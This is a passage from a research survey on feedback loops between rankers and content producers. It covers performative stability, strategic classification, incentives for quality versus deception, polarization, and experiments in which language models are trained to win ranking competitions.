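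Farina and Perdomo removed the condition by extending their theorem on stable mixtures to several learners. If every learner uses a no-regret algorithm, a random draw from the past rounds is stable to within the largest average regret among them, regardless of how many learners there are or how strongly they interact. In the linear example, both sides could fit their choices to all past data, which means setting η = κ = 1/t in round t. The condition on speeds then holds from the second round on, and the deviations shrink roughly as 1/t.

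The draw picks a whole round, with all the models deployed in it. If competing operators each drew independently from their own past models, they would combine models that were never deployed together, and the guarantee would not cover the resulting data. Competitors would have to coordinate their draws to keep using the mixture.

### Data that depend on past models

Sellers usually edit their existing pages instead of starting over, so the next log depends on the last one as well as on the assistant. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, replaced the distribution map with a transition map, which takes the previous data d and the deployed model θ and returns the new data:

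d′ = Tr(d; θ).

If a unit change in either d or θ moves the new data by at most L, retraining converges when L(1 + β/γ) < 1. Without memory, Lβ/γ < 1 would be enough.

Their example shows that the stricter condition matters. Let the loss be squared error and the data a single number, d, which becomes d′ = 1 + 0.6d + 0.6θ after model θ is deployed. Without the term 0.6d, each retraining would change the model by 0.6 times as much as the previous one. With it, each change is 1.2 times the previous one, and the model grows without limit. If the operator instead kept one model in place, each unit of θ would eventually shift the data by 1.5. An operator that measured the reaction right after a deployment would find 0.6 and wrongly conclude that retraining would settle.

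Brown and colleagues also considered a case where memory doesn't make convergence harder. The population has k groups, in which one group reacts to the current model, another to the model one round earlier, and so on. Retraining every round converges under the same condition as without memory, and so does retraining only every k rounds, once all groups are reacting to the latest model. In a simulation with three groups of 18,357 loan applicants each, waiting required fewer retrainings when feedback was weak or moderate, but retraining every round always took less time overall.

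With moderately strong feedback and retraining every round, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest group over the first ten rounds because of its head start. Waiting before retraining reduced this only to 2.09%. The advantage disappeared in the simulation once the model settled. Sellers with generators might gain a similar advantage over those who write by hand.

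### Who leads and who follows

In the linear example, speed affects whether the loop settles but not where, because the sellers respond to the current weight without considering how the operator will respond to them. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, showed that when the slower side learns to anticipate the faster one, speed also changes where the loop settles.

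If the operator updates much less often than the sellers, the sellers adapt fully to each assistant before the next one arrives. The operator can then try different assistants and learn which works best after the sellers have responded, as Jury does in strategic classification. If the operator updates much more often, the sellers are in Jury's position. The operator fits a new assistant to each choice of pages before the sellers can change them again, so the sellers learn to choose pages that lead to a favourable assistant.

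Both sides can do better when the sellers lead. Zrnic and colleagues proved this for a linear regression in which sellers can shift their features by up to B. Suppose the true coefficients have length 1 and sellers shift their features by d in the direction that the regression rewards. Refitting shrinks the coefficients' length to 1/(1 + d²), so sellers' scores rise by d/(1 + d²), which is highest at d = 1. With B = 3, sellers who lead therefore shift by 1 and gain 0.5. If the operator leads, sellers take its coefficients as given, shift by the full 3 and gain 0.3. The operator's extra loss is 0.25 when the sellers lead and 0.45 when the operator leads.

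This regression has no constant term, which matters because a constant could absorb a shift that everyone makes. But Zrnic and colleagues also studied a logistic regression where only people with a true label of 0 can manipulate their features. They proved that neither side does worse there when people lead. In some of their simulations, both sides did strictly better.

A larger problem for a shop is that the people in this model act as a single player. In the linear example, suppose a seller's payoff is 1.5wm − ½m², which makes 1.5w the best amount of padding, as before. If all sellers together anticipated the operator's response, they would cut padding from 0.46 to 0.27. The weight would rise from 0.31 to 0.59, and their payoff would nearly double, from 0.11 to 0.20. But any single seller would then gain by raising its padding to 0.89, because one seller's page barely affects the weight.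 Zrnic and colleagues cite ride-share drivers who log off together to trigger higher prices, but competing sellers usually lack that coordination.

The theorems also assume that one side learns far faster than the other. In one set of simulations, the slower side made 50,000 updates, and the faster side made 200 between each update and the next. A company that retrains weekly will never come close to those numbers.

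### When slow learning discourages effort

A no-regret algorithm changes its recommendations only gradually, which can remove producers' reason to make good content. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2026) proved this for producers who plan ahead and publish something new every round.

In each round one user arrives, and the platform picks one of P producers before seeing what any of them has just made. The chosen producer receives a payoff of 1. Making content of quality x reduces its producer's payoff by xᶜ, whether or not the platform picks that producer. Producers discount future payoffs by a factor δ < 1 per round. As in the earlier model by Jagadeesan and colleagues, content can suit some users better than others, so each piece is a vector whose length is its quality x and whose direction reflects which users it suits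 best.

The platform uses LinHedge, a standard no-regret algorithm. Apart from some random exploration, it picks each producer with a probability proportional to exp(ηS), where S is the total value the current user would have gotten from that producer's past content and η is a learning rate.

Suppose a producer makes something of quality x in one round instead of something worthless. Hu and colleagues showed that this raises its chance of being picked in any later round by at most ηx. Added up over the future and discounted, the gain is at most ηxδ/(1 − δ). The producer will not pay more than that, so xᶜ ≤ ηxδ/(1 − δ), and if c is above 1,

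x ≤ (ηδ/(1 − δ))^(1/(c − 1)).

No-regret algorithms typically let η shrink like 1/√t. With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, quality in round t is then at most about 9/√t, which is 0.09 after 10,000 rounds and 0.009 after a million. Users can't get more value than the producers put in, so their benefit goes to zero too. Hu and colleagues proved a similar result for LinEXP3, an algorithm for platforms that see only how users respond to the content they were shown.

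By the same argument, a generator that cut every cost to a tenth would raise this limit tenfold. The limit would still fall to zero, but it would take a hundred times as many rounds to reach any given level.

A higher learning rate seems the obvious remedy, but Hu and colleagues found that there may then be no equilibrium in which all producers make the same definite choices. They instead added a punishment: the platform permanently stops recommending any producer whose quality falls below a threshold. For content that varies only in quality, they call this algorithm PunishHedge and set the threshold just below

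(δ/P)^(1/c).

A producer that makes no effort gains immediately but loses its one-in-P chance of being picked from the next round on. At this threshold, staying in the running is just worth the effort. With δ = 0.9, c = 2 and ten producers, the threshold is about 0.3. Every producer meets it in every round except the last, when producers have no future exposure to lose. Under LinHedge, the limit on quality drops below 0.3 after about 900 rounds.

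The threshold falls as P rises because each producer gets a smaller share of the exposure. PunishUserUtility, a more elaborate algorithm, avoids this by giving each producer its own standard. It sends each user to the remaining producer whose standard suits that user best, and it removes any producer whose content would give any kind of user less than that producer's standard requires. The platform sets the standards to maximize users' benefit while keeping each producer's costs low enough that no producer gains by leaving.

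If all users want the same thing, the best standards can send everyone to a single producer, who then has reason to reach a quality of about 0.95 instead of 0.3. The model has no prices, so it leaves out an important reason why a shop might not want a single seller. If users differ, producers can specialize. Hu and colleagues proved that the algorithm is optimal in the limit of infinite c if there are at least as many producers as kinds of users. For ordinary costs, there is still a wide gap between the benefit the algorithm guarantees users and the proven ceiling for any algorithm. With two groups of users who value entirely different things, δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the guarantee is about 0.67 and the ceiling is 3.

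These guarantees assume that the platform sees the quality of everything each producer makes, including what it never recommended. Hu and colleagues leave open how to punish producers when the platform sees only users' responses. The platform must also know roughly what quality costs to produce and how much producers value the future, because if it sets the threshold too high, producers will accept removal rather than meet it. If a quality check wrongly failed good content 1% of the time, an honest producer would be removed after about 100 rounds on average.

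### Why learning can stabilize while quality collapses

Farina and Perdomo prove that no-regret learning leads to stability, while Hu and colleagues prove that it can drive quality to zero. Both can be true because regret compares rankers only on the content that actually appeared.

Suppose two producers both make content of quality 0.01. Users get at most 0.01 whichever one the platform recommends, so no fixed choice would have done better and the regret is zero. With δ = 0.9 and c = 2, the threat of removal could have brought quality close to 0.67. Regret doesn't count this loss, because the better content never existed. To detect the loss, an operator would have to compare the long-run results of different learning algorithms, each with producers who had adapted to it.

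The gap between stability and optimality appears here too, but it comes from the learning rule instead of the model. Gradual learning keeps the platform's regret low, but it also delays the reward for quality so long that impatient producers no longer care about it.

### When users and creators both change

Users' tastes can change as well. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) represents each user's taste and each creator's content as a vector of length 1. When a user sees content, their taste moves towards it if the two vectors point in broadly the same direction, and away from it otherwise. Creators move towards users who like their content and away from those who dislike it.

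Lin and colleagues proved that if every creator always has at least some fixed chance of reaching every user, this system polarizes from almost every starting point, meaning that all the vectors end up arbitrarily close to a single point or to two opposite points. The proof assumes that users move less than half the way in each step and that creators move more slowly than users, but the system also polarized in simulations that broke these conditions.

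The proof first shows that a polarized system stays polarized. It then constructs, from almost any state, a finite sequence of recommendations that leads to polarization. If every recommendation has probability at least p₀, m users receive any particular set of recommendations with probability at least p₀ᵐ. The required sequence therefore always has some chance of occurring, and with unlimited attempts it eventually will.

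This argument gives no useful estimate of how long polarization takes. With 100 users and 50 equally likely creators, the probability of one particular set of recommendations is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. Lin and colleagues leave the speed an open question, but their simulations of a system this size polarized within 1,000 steps, so such systems must usually polarize by a different path from the one in the proof.

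The result implies that adding random recommendations to increase variety does not prevent polarization, because these recommendations let every creator reach every user. Rewarding variety in each user's recommendations does not prevent it either. When everyone sees a similar mix of creators, all creators get feedback from similar audiences and move in similar directions.

Showing each user only the k most relevant creators works better. With n creators, the system can then remain in about n/k separate clusters. Lin and colleagues measured polarization by the average absolute similarity between creators, which is 1 when they all lie on one line. In simulations with 50 creators and ten-dimensional vectors, this average was 1.00 without a cut-off, 0.50 with k = 10 and 0.27 with k = 1. Creators placed at random would also score about 0.27, so almost no polarization occurred with k = 1.

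The drawback is that each user sees very little variety. At k = 10, the measured variety of a user's recommendations was essentially zero, compared with 0.42 without a cut-off. The platform as a whole stays diverse because it shows different content to different audiences.

They also tried hiding content that falls below a relevance threshold. Hiding only what users would dislike still led to severe polarization, but a much stricter threshold reduced it. Polarization was also weaker when some features of users never changed, which may be one reason why real platforms look less polarized than the theorem predicts. It was worse when creators adapted faster, so generators that let creators follow their audiences more quickly could also increase polarization.

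### A language model trained on rank

None of these theorems fully covers the case where a generator is trained to rank well and the ranker is trained on clicks. How much they apply depends partly on how the developers train the generator.

If producers fine-tune their generator to imitate top-ranked pages, the generator and the ranker are both predictors, and each one's data depend on the other, as in Narang and colleagues' framework. But the framework's convergence theorem is hard to apply here for the same reasons as with a single neural ranker: the losses aren't strongly convex, and ranks change in jumps.

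If the generators instead use reinforcement learning with rank as the reward, even the definition of stability stops being useful. Once a page and its rank are in the log, the reward is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the generator's parameters, so every generator is trivially a best fit to its own log. Training improves the generator only by changing which pages it writes, and the definition of stability holds those pages fixed. Narang and colleagues also study Nash equilibria, in which each learner accounts for its own effect on the data. That concept suits this setting, but their methods for finding such equilibria require the learners' combined gradients to be strongly monotone, and there is no reason to expect this of two neural networks.

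The ranker's guarantee is the most robust part of Farina and Perdomo's result. It still holds for an operator that retrains only the last layer of its network with a no-regret algorithm, even when earlier rankers have shaped the generator.

Brown and colleagues' convergence theorem fails for a different reason. It implies that under a fixed ranker, the data would always settle in the same state, whatever happened before. But a generator may keep using a trick it learned under an earlier ranker, so the final state could depend on the order in which the operator deployed its rankers.

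Zrnic and colleagues' assumption that sellers act as one could become more realistic if many sellers used the same generator. If its developer trained it on all their results together, the training could discourage padding, because padding is worthless when every page has it. Training a separate generator for each seller would not discourage padding for this reason.

Lin and colleagues' theorem assumes that each creator has a single vector, but a generator can write a different page for each audience, so its owner doesn't have to choose a cluster. The theorem also assumes that users' tastes change in response to content, which is more plausible for political videos than for lamps.

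Hu and colleagues' result depends on the platform choosing a producer before it sees the new content. A ranker that reads pages rewards anything visible in the text immediately, so slow learning doesn't discourage producers from working on it. The result still applies to quality that shoppers discover only after buying, such as whether a lamp flickers. A generator trained only on each page's immediate rank gives no weight to later rounds (δ = 0), so the limit on that kind of quality is zero from the start.

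## Proofs about when ranking rewards deception

None of the models of competing producers so far separates what raises a page's rank from what helps its readers. Suppose a seller can improve its lamp and the information on its page by an amount a, at a cost of c₁a²/2. It can also make the lamp seem better than it is by an amount d, at a cost of c₂d²/2. The assistant rewards both with weight 1, so the seller's payoff is

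a + d − c₁a²/2 − c₂d²/2,

and its best choices are a = 1/c₁ and d = 1/c₂. Shoppers benefit from quality and lose from deception, so they get a − d.

| | c₁ | c₂ | Quality a | Deception d | Shoppers get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| AI halves both costs | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AI mainly helps deception | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

In the last row, quality doubles but deception rises eightfold. Here, a generator that cuts both costs by the same factor multiplies the shoppers' gain by that factor. Shoppers lose only if deception becomes cheaper than quality. This is plausible for lamps, because a generator can write "flicker-free" in a second but can't change the electronics. It is less plausible for how-to articles, where the text is the product and a generator can improve it.

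If the assistant gives quality and deception the same weight w, shoppers gain w(1/c₁ − 1/c₂). When deception costs less than quality, any positive w harms shoppers, and the operator can only ignore the cues it sees or look for others that quality and deception affect differently.

Sellers in this model always provide some quality because the first bit costs almost nothing. This result depends on how costs rise with quality. In *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people trying to pass an acceptance threshold manipulate without improving if improvement is too hard, and do a mixture of both otherwise.

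### Making quality the cheapest way to rise

In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) worked out which scoring rules lead people to improve rather than game the score. In their model, a person divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions, and the evaluator sees only the features that these actions affect.

In their classroom example, a teacher sees a test score and a homework score. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each. An hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test score alone, and an hour of copying homework adds 3 points to the homework score alone. If only the test counts, cheating on it earns 3 points an hour and studying earns 2. If both scores count equally, studying earns 4 points an hour and either kind of cheating earns 3.

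The general condition compares how much effort each approach takes. To match the scores from an hour of studying, a student who cheats needs 40 minutes for each score, or 80 minutes for both, so studying takes less time.

In the shop example, the product page corresponds to the test and customer reviews to the homework. A better lamp improves both cues, while a false description improves only the page and fake reviews improve only the reviews. Suppose an hour of real improvement adds 2 points to each cue, and a generator raises the yield of each kind of faking from 3 points an hour to 5. Faking the same gains then takes 2/5 + 2/5 = 0.8 hours, and the seller can use the remaining 0.2 hours to raise its score further. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that if a rule never lowers a seller's score when all the seller's cues rise, it cannot induce real improvement in this situation. They also proved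 that if no such switch to faking is possible, some weighted sum of the cues makes improvement the best choice, and an algorithm can find the weights quickly.

As in the cost model, the existence of such weights depends on how much effort gaming takes compared with quality. The size of the effort budget and diminishing returns don't affect whether they exist.

Adding a third cue that sellers must fake separately would raise the time needed for faking from 0.8 hours to 1.2 and make improvement worthwhile again. But adding cues doesn't help if one generator can fake them all in a single step, for example if an hour of faking adds 3 points to every cue and an hour of improvement adds 2.

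In the model, a single person knows the rule and faces no competitors, and the evaluator knows how each action affects each feature. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the model to people who don't fully understand the classifier. The assumption about what the evaluator knows is harder to meet.

### Why the operator needs to know causes

Suppose that in past sales, buyers were more satisfied with lamps that had full specifications. The specifications may have helped buyers choose a suitable lamp, or makers of good lamps may be more likely to publish them. Rewarding specifications will make buyers more satisfied only in the first case, but the sales log can look the same in both.

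Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, define the improvement that a rule brings about as

average true outcome after people react − average true outcome before.

If this is positive, the rule incentivizes improvement, and otherwise it incentivizes gaming. A rule that passes this test can still reward a good deal of deception. In the first row of the table above, shoppers gain 0.25 even though deception accounts for a third of what raised the lamp's rank.

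Miller and colleagues proved that anyone who could always find a rule that incentivizes improvement, whenever one exists, could also work out which variables cause which. Suppose two variables are causally linked in an unknown direction. We treat one as the outcome, let people change only the other, and look for a rule that improves the outcome. Such a rule exists only if the variable people can change causes the outcome, so knowing whether one exists reveals the direction. Repeating this once per link determines every direction, which is generally impossible from observed data alone. The proof assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect on average.

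They add that these are "not hardness results per se". An operator can find causes by experiment, for example by adding specifications to randomly chosen pages and comparing how satisfied buyers are later.

Sorting cues into causes and non-causes isn't enough, though. In one of their examples, a rule rewards only a consequence of quality and still raises quality, because changing the cause and the consequence together takes less effort than faking the consequence alone. A star rating doesn't make a lamp better, but rewarding high ratings can lead to better lamps if making a good lamp is the easiest way to earn them. A generator that writes convincing fake reviews could reverse this without any change to the ranking rule.

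*Learning under Imitative Strategic Behavior with Unforeseeable Outcomes* (2024) likewise argues that labelling a visible cue as causal or non-causal can be meaningless, since the same change in the cue can come from improvement or gaming. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops the fixed division between causal and non-causal cues, and in its model, where people manipulate depends on the classifier in use.

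### What the log measures

Some of these experiments can happen automatically through retraining. In *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics*, Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues (2020) describe a university whose past data link success to both school grades and the make of car that parents drive to the visit day. If the university rewards expensive cars, applicants rent them, so cars stop predicting success and the next admissions formula gives them less weight. Grades keep their weight when rewarded, because applicants respond by studying more and then do better at university.

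For linear regression, Bechavod and colleagues proved that periodic retraining on all past data recovers the true effect of every feature, given a suitable way of choosing between equally good fits. Their theorem requires people to actually change their features. Lying about a feature never changes the outcome, even if the feature matters, so false claims about brightness could make brightness look irrelevant to satisfaction. The retrained assistant would then stop rewarding lamps that really are bright.

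Retraining also needs a log that contains the right outcome. Suppose lamp quality has a variance of 1 and sellers can't change it. Half the sellers have a generator with c₂ = 0.5, and the rest never exaggerate. The assistant sees only how good each lamp appears, which is its quality plus any exaggeration, and gives appearance the weight w. Sellers with a generator then exaggerate by 2w. The table shows the results of fitting a line with a constant term to three kinds of log.

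| Outcome in the log | Best-fitting weight | Weight at rest | Exaggeration at rest | Full retraining from w = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases (follow appearance) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Quality | 1/(1 + w²) | 0.68 | 1.36 | 1, 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 |
| Quality minus exaggeration | (1 − w²)/(1 + w²) | 0.54 | 1.09 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The assistant trained on purchases fits its data perfectly whatever the sellers do, because exaggeration sells lamps just as well as quality does. It settles after one retraining and is both performatively stable and performatively optimal, but it also produces the most exaggeration of the three.

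If the log contains quality, retraining discounts appearance, but not enough. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2022) shows that a decision maker should commit to underusing data that people can manipulate, because relying less on the data makes the data more informative. The paper describes the best rule as flatter than the one at which retraining settles. Here a weight of 0.59 predicts quality best, with an average squared error of 0.29, compared with 0.32 where retraining settles. The operator would have to hold the weight at 0.59, since retraining on the resulting data would raise it to 0.74.

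The third log, which counts exaggeration against a lamp, leads to the least exaggeration, but the weight never settles under full retraining. It overshoots each time, as in the example of padded specifications. If the operator moves the weight only halfway each time, it converges to 0.54.

Platforms that train on engagement have a problem like that of the shop that trains on purchases. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022) shows that sessions can get longer because content has improved, which helps users, or because it has become harder to stop watching, which hurts them. The platform can't tell which from session lengths alone. Adding up more kinds of engagement doesn't solve this by itself. According to *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a score based on a weighted sum of signals can't treat content differently depending on whether its engagement is reflective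 or reactive.

### When discovery comes too late

Purchases are a misleading label mainly because they happen before shoppers know what they have bought. To find how much discovery is needed, we return to the first model, now with quality and deception as separate inputs to the assistant. Suppose a share p of deceived shoppers discover the deception before the operator closes the log. Each unit of deception adds +1 to the label if it is still undiscovered and −1 if it has been discovered. Retraining then gives deception a weight of 1 − 2p.

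With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, quality is 1 and deception is 2(1 − 2p), so shoppers get 4p − 1 as long as p is at most one half. They break even when a quarter of them find out in time, and deception falls to zero when half of them do. In general, the break-even share is ½(1 − c₂/c₁), which approaches one half as the cost of deception, c₂, approaches zero.

The share depends on the product as well as on how long the operator waits. For example, buyers notice a dim lamp on the first evening but may never connect their headaches with a lamp that flickers.

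*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies late discovery of a product's faults. In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time and sets its price. Some bad products are "glossy", meaning they hide their faults for a while. After the gloss wears off, bad news about the product arrives at random. With AI, the platform can tell from other customers' behaviour which products are glossy, but the user doesn't realize that it knows.

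If gloss wears off quickly, the platform's knowledge makes users better off, because the platform gains little by pushing glossy products and mostly steers people to good ones. If gloss lasts, users are worse off than if the platform had known nothing, while its profits rise. In that case, a larger catalogue harms users further because it gives the platform more glossy products to choose from. Acemoglu and colleagues assume a platform that knowingly seeks profit, but a ranker trained on early purchases could favour the same products without anyone intending it.

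Timing also matters when the label comes from ratings. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that training a simulated shopping assistant on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but lowered users' real benefit. Training on ratings given after a simulated outcome avoided this.

### Clickbait that users can see

Some gaming needs no discovery because users recognize it at once. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study producers who choose a quality q and an amount of gaming g, such as a sensational headline. In their main example, engagement is q + g and the producer's cost is q + kg, where k is below 1, so gaming is the cheaper way to gain engagement. A user gets

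u₀ + q − g/t,

where u₀ is the value of content made without any effort and t is the user's tolerance for gaming. Users refuse anything that would leave them worse off than nothing. The platform shows each user the most engaging content that the user would accept.

Producers therefore add gaming until users are about to leave, and can add more only if they also raise quality. If all users have the same tolerance and gaming isn't free, then in every equilibrium content with more gaming is at least as good as content with less, so a sensational headline doesn't indicate a poor article.

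With two producers, t = 1 and u₀ = 0, gaming equals quality, and a page of quality q takes (1 + k)q of effort. As in the effort contest with one prize, producers randomize. Each draws q uniformly between 0 and 1/(1 + k). Users see the better page, whose average quality is 2/(3(1 + k)), or 0.67 if gaming takes no effort and 0.44 if k = 0.5. Quality falls as gaming gets harder because producers still need to game to compete, which leaves less effort for quality. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that publishing the ranking metric could improve what users see by making gaming easier.

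In the lamp model, making deception easier had the opposite effect. The results differ because Immorlica and colleagues assume that users can judge content before consuming it, so producers must offset all their gaming with quality. They acknowledge that this is a simplification. Sellers don't have to offset a false claim that shoppers believe, so the paper's argument for transparency applies to attention-grabbing headlines but not to false specifications.

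Gaming can eliminate users' entire benefit even when it is visible. Suppose effortless content is worth u₀ = 1 and gaming is free. Under engagement ranking, producers add gaming until users get 0. If the platform instead picked at random from acceptable content, producers would have no reason to game or make any effort, and users would get 1. When all users have the same tolerance, engagement ranking never serves them better than random choice. With two kinds of users, Immorlica and colleagues found that engagement ranking could serve users better when the two tolerances were fairly close, while random choice could serve them better when the tolerances were far apart.

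Ranking by quality does better than ranking by engagement where the platform can measure quality. When gaming is free and users have N sufficiently different levels of tolerance, the average quality they consume can fall to 1/N or less under engagement ranking, while ranking by quality gives two thirds. Under engagement ranking, each producer aims at one kind of user and can win only a small part of the audience, so it invests little in quality. With enough kinds of users, ranking by quality can produce more engagement than ranking by engagement, which can't happen when all users are alike.

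### Audiences that remember

Buyers who discover a deception can punish it by going elsewhere next time. In the lamp model, suppose that each unit of quality also earns a seller future sales worth r today, and each unit of deception loses the seller the same amount. The seller's best choices become a = (1 + r)/c₁ and, for r up to 1, d = (1 − r)/c₂. With c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 0.5, shoppers get 3r − 1, so they gain if r is above one third. If r reaches 1, sellers stop deceiving them. In general, shoppers gain if r is above (c₁ − c₂)/(c₁ + c₂), so a generator that makes deception cheaper raises the amount of repeat business needed for shoppers to gain.

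A coffee roaster may well be above this threshold, but a lamp seller whose customers return once a decade probably isn't. A seller that can reopen under a new name has an r close to zero.

Scoring rules can also induce a wider range of behaviour when dealings are repeated. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes a multi-round version of Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, by Harris and colleagues, in which improvements carry over to later rounds but gaming doesn't. In the earlier example, faking took 0.8 hours for each hour of improvement. If the improvement counts in two rounds and the seller has to fake its cues again each time, faking takes 1.6 hours, so improving is quicker. However, a false description of a lamp also carries over because it stays online, so improvement may not have this advantage in a shop.

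Audiences can also turn to cues that are harder to produce. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied an online labour platform that gave some workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Letters became better tailored to the job posts, but the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%, and fell further among experienced employers. Employers relied more on work histories. That protects them from generated letters, but it probably hurts capable newcomers, who have no work history.

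### When selective audiences are not enough

Checking content takes effort, and people who don't check benefit from those who do. *An Attention Economy Model of Co-Evolution Between Content Quality and Audience Selectivity* (Chujyo, Okada and colleagues, 2026) models both producers and consumers. Producers choose whether to put effort into their content, and they earn the same amount per view either way. Consumers either choose items at random or make an effort to find the good ones. In both groups, strategies with higher payoffs become more common.

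One of the paper's numerical examples has 20 producers and 100 consumers, and each consumer looks at half of the items. A producer loses 2 by making a good item and gains 1 from each view. A consumer gains 3 more from a good item than from a poor one, and loses 2 by being selective. The system can settle with 93% of producers making good items and only 3.7% of consumers being selective. So few selective consumers are enough to motivate producers because they view only good items. If more consumers were selective, even more producers would make good items, and being selective would no longer be worthwhile.

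This correction can fail completely. Let m be the number of items, σ the share of them that each consumer looks at, and b the extra value of a good item. If the cost of being selective exceeds

mσ(1 − σ)b,

which is 15 here, good content disappears from any starting point. The decline isn't gradual. As the cost rises from 2 to 15, the share of producers who make an effort at the better resting point falls from 93% to 50%, and beyond 15 it drops to zero. Chujyo and colleagues suggest, tentatively, that AI-generated content raises this cost by making reliable items harder to pick out.

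Even below the threshold, the state with no effort and no selectivity is stable against small changes. With a cost of 2, being selective isn't worthwhile while fewer than one producer in 15 makes an effort. A platform that has already lost most of its good content may therefore not recover when the cost of checking falls.

Increasing the number of items has a different effect. If it grows from 20 to 1,000 while each consumer still looks at ten and all costs stay the same, the paper's formulas show that the system can settle with every consumer being selective and half of the producers making an effort. Views are spread over more items, so producers gain less from effort, and a few selective consumers are no longer enough to sustain it.

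In Chujyo and colleagues' model, consumers who incur the cost of being selective identify good items without error. That cost is effectively infinite when no consumer can check a claim, such as how long a new lamp will last.

Their model also has no ranker, and adding one could weaken the correction further. Suppose 4% of shoppers see through false claims and avoid the lamps that make them, while the other 96% believe the claims and buy. If the assistant learns from everyone's purchases, the discovery model above gives deception a weight of 1 − 2 × 0.04 = 0.92, close to the weight of 1 it would have if nobody saw through the claims. When deception takes little effort, a quarter of shoppers would have to see through it just for shoppers to break even. A careful minority could protect the rest only if its judgments counted for more than its purchases, for instance through reviews or a reward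 for claims that the operator can verify.

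## Experiments on how content changes when language models write for a ranker

In 2017, Raifer and colleagues ran ranking competitions in which students wrote real text, whereas producers in the proofs choose a point in a feature space. Each student edited a document to raise its rank for a given query, saw the new ranking, and edited again, without learning how the ranker worked. Students who lost tended to imitate the documents that had won.

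Imitating past winners makes sense here because they are the only evidence of what the ranker ranks highly. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), imitation is an equilibrium if producers don't know what the ranker ranks highest and each tries to limit how much it could regret its choice.

*CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) replaced student competitors with language models, because competitions among students are hard to repeat with a new ranker. Four or five copies of a small model, each with its own persona, such as an English teacher or a professional editor, each edited a document for 30 rounds. Like the students, the models imitated winners, and their documents became more alike than those of students in an earlier competition. The amount of outright copying depended on the model. With Gemma 2, only about half of the five documents in a game were still distinct by the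 end.

Imitation also spread good content. When Mordo and colleagues told the models not to copy, the winning documents became less relevant and lower in quality, perhaps because the documents worth copying were usually relevant. On average, 2.3 to 2.7 out of three crowd workers accepted the models' winning documents as valid text rather than spam or keyword stuffing, compared with about 2.1 for the students' winning documents.

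The choice of language model affected the competitions more than the choice of ranker did. So if most sellers in a shop used the same generator, its tendencies might shape the pages more than the assistant's preferences would.

The models' edits also shrank over the rounds until the documents hardly changed. This may not be the stability that game theorists study, because a model can stop making substantial edits even though a better page exists.

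### Training a generator on rankings

A later experiment, in which a trained generator beat untrained ones, suggests that better pages did exist. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models by reinforcement learning from ranker feedback. The training used only the ranker's ordering of documents, not its scores or parameters. Each training example consisted of a prompt, the highest-ranked document and the lowest-ranked one. Training made the model more likely to write documents like the first and less likely to write documents like the second.

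They built these pairs in two ways. For the static data, a model wrote a relevant document for each of 450 queries and then five variations of it, and the variations the ranker placed highest and lowest formed a pair. For the competitive data, five copies of the model played a 30-round game for each query, and every round supplied a pair. The prompts in these games included earlier rankings, so the model could also learn how to respond to competitors.

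Mordo and colleagues then entered each trained generator in games against untrained opponents on 50 new queries. With five players, each would win 20% of rounds by chance. The table shows how often the trained generator ranked first when its prompt contained the full rankings from the last two rounds.

| Generator | Training data | Wins against other models | Wins against untrained copies of itself |
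|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Static | 29% | 58% |
| Mistral | Competitive | 60% | 75% |
| Gemma | Competitive | 34% | 54% |
| Qwen | Competitive | 33% | 49% |
| Llama | Competitive | 24% | 59% |

Mistral was the weakest of the four before training. When Llama faced other models, it did no better than its best opponent, so the training doesn't guarantee an advantage.

Mordo and colleagues conclude from the gap between static and competitive data that a generator has to learn about its opponents as well as the ranker. That is plausible, but the competitive procedure, as they describe it, also produces about 30 times as many pairs, so some of the gap may come from having more data.

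The advantage partly survived a change of ranker. When Mistral trained on the E5 ranker, it won 60% of rounds under E5 but only 27% to 29% under three others. When it trained on Contriever, it won 44% to 58% under rankers it had never seen, with the highest figure under a word-matching formula that has no neural network. An operator that replaces its ranker therefore can't count on removing what generators learned from the old one. This is evidence against the assumption, common in the proofs about retraining, that the data depend only on the current model.

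Training for rank didn't make the documents less faithful to their originals. In most rounds, the original document supported a larger share of the trained generator's sentences than of the untrained one's. But the share was not very high for either generator. It was above one half in the first four rounds, so many sentences could still have been unsupported. Some of those may have been true, but the measure doesn't distinguish them from false ones. These results also don't show whether models deceive when an audience rewards them.

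### Whether winning pages remain good pages

Gao and colleagues' 20-round experiment, mentioned earlier for its random-target control, tested whether resembling the winners still indicates quality once everyone tries to resemble them. The documents came from *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025), which covers three kinds of product recommendation and three kinds of question answering. Gao and colleagues sampled 20 queries from each of these six domains, with five to ten documents per query.

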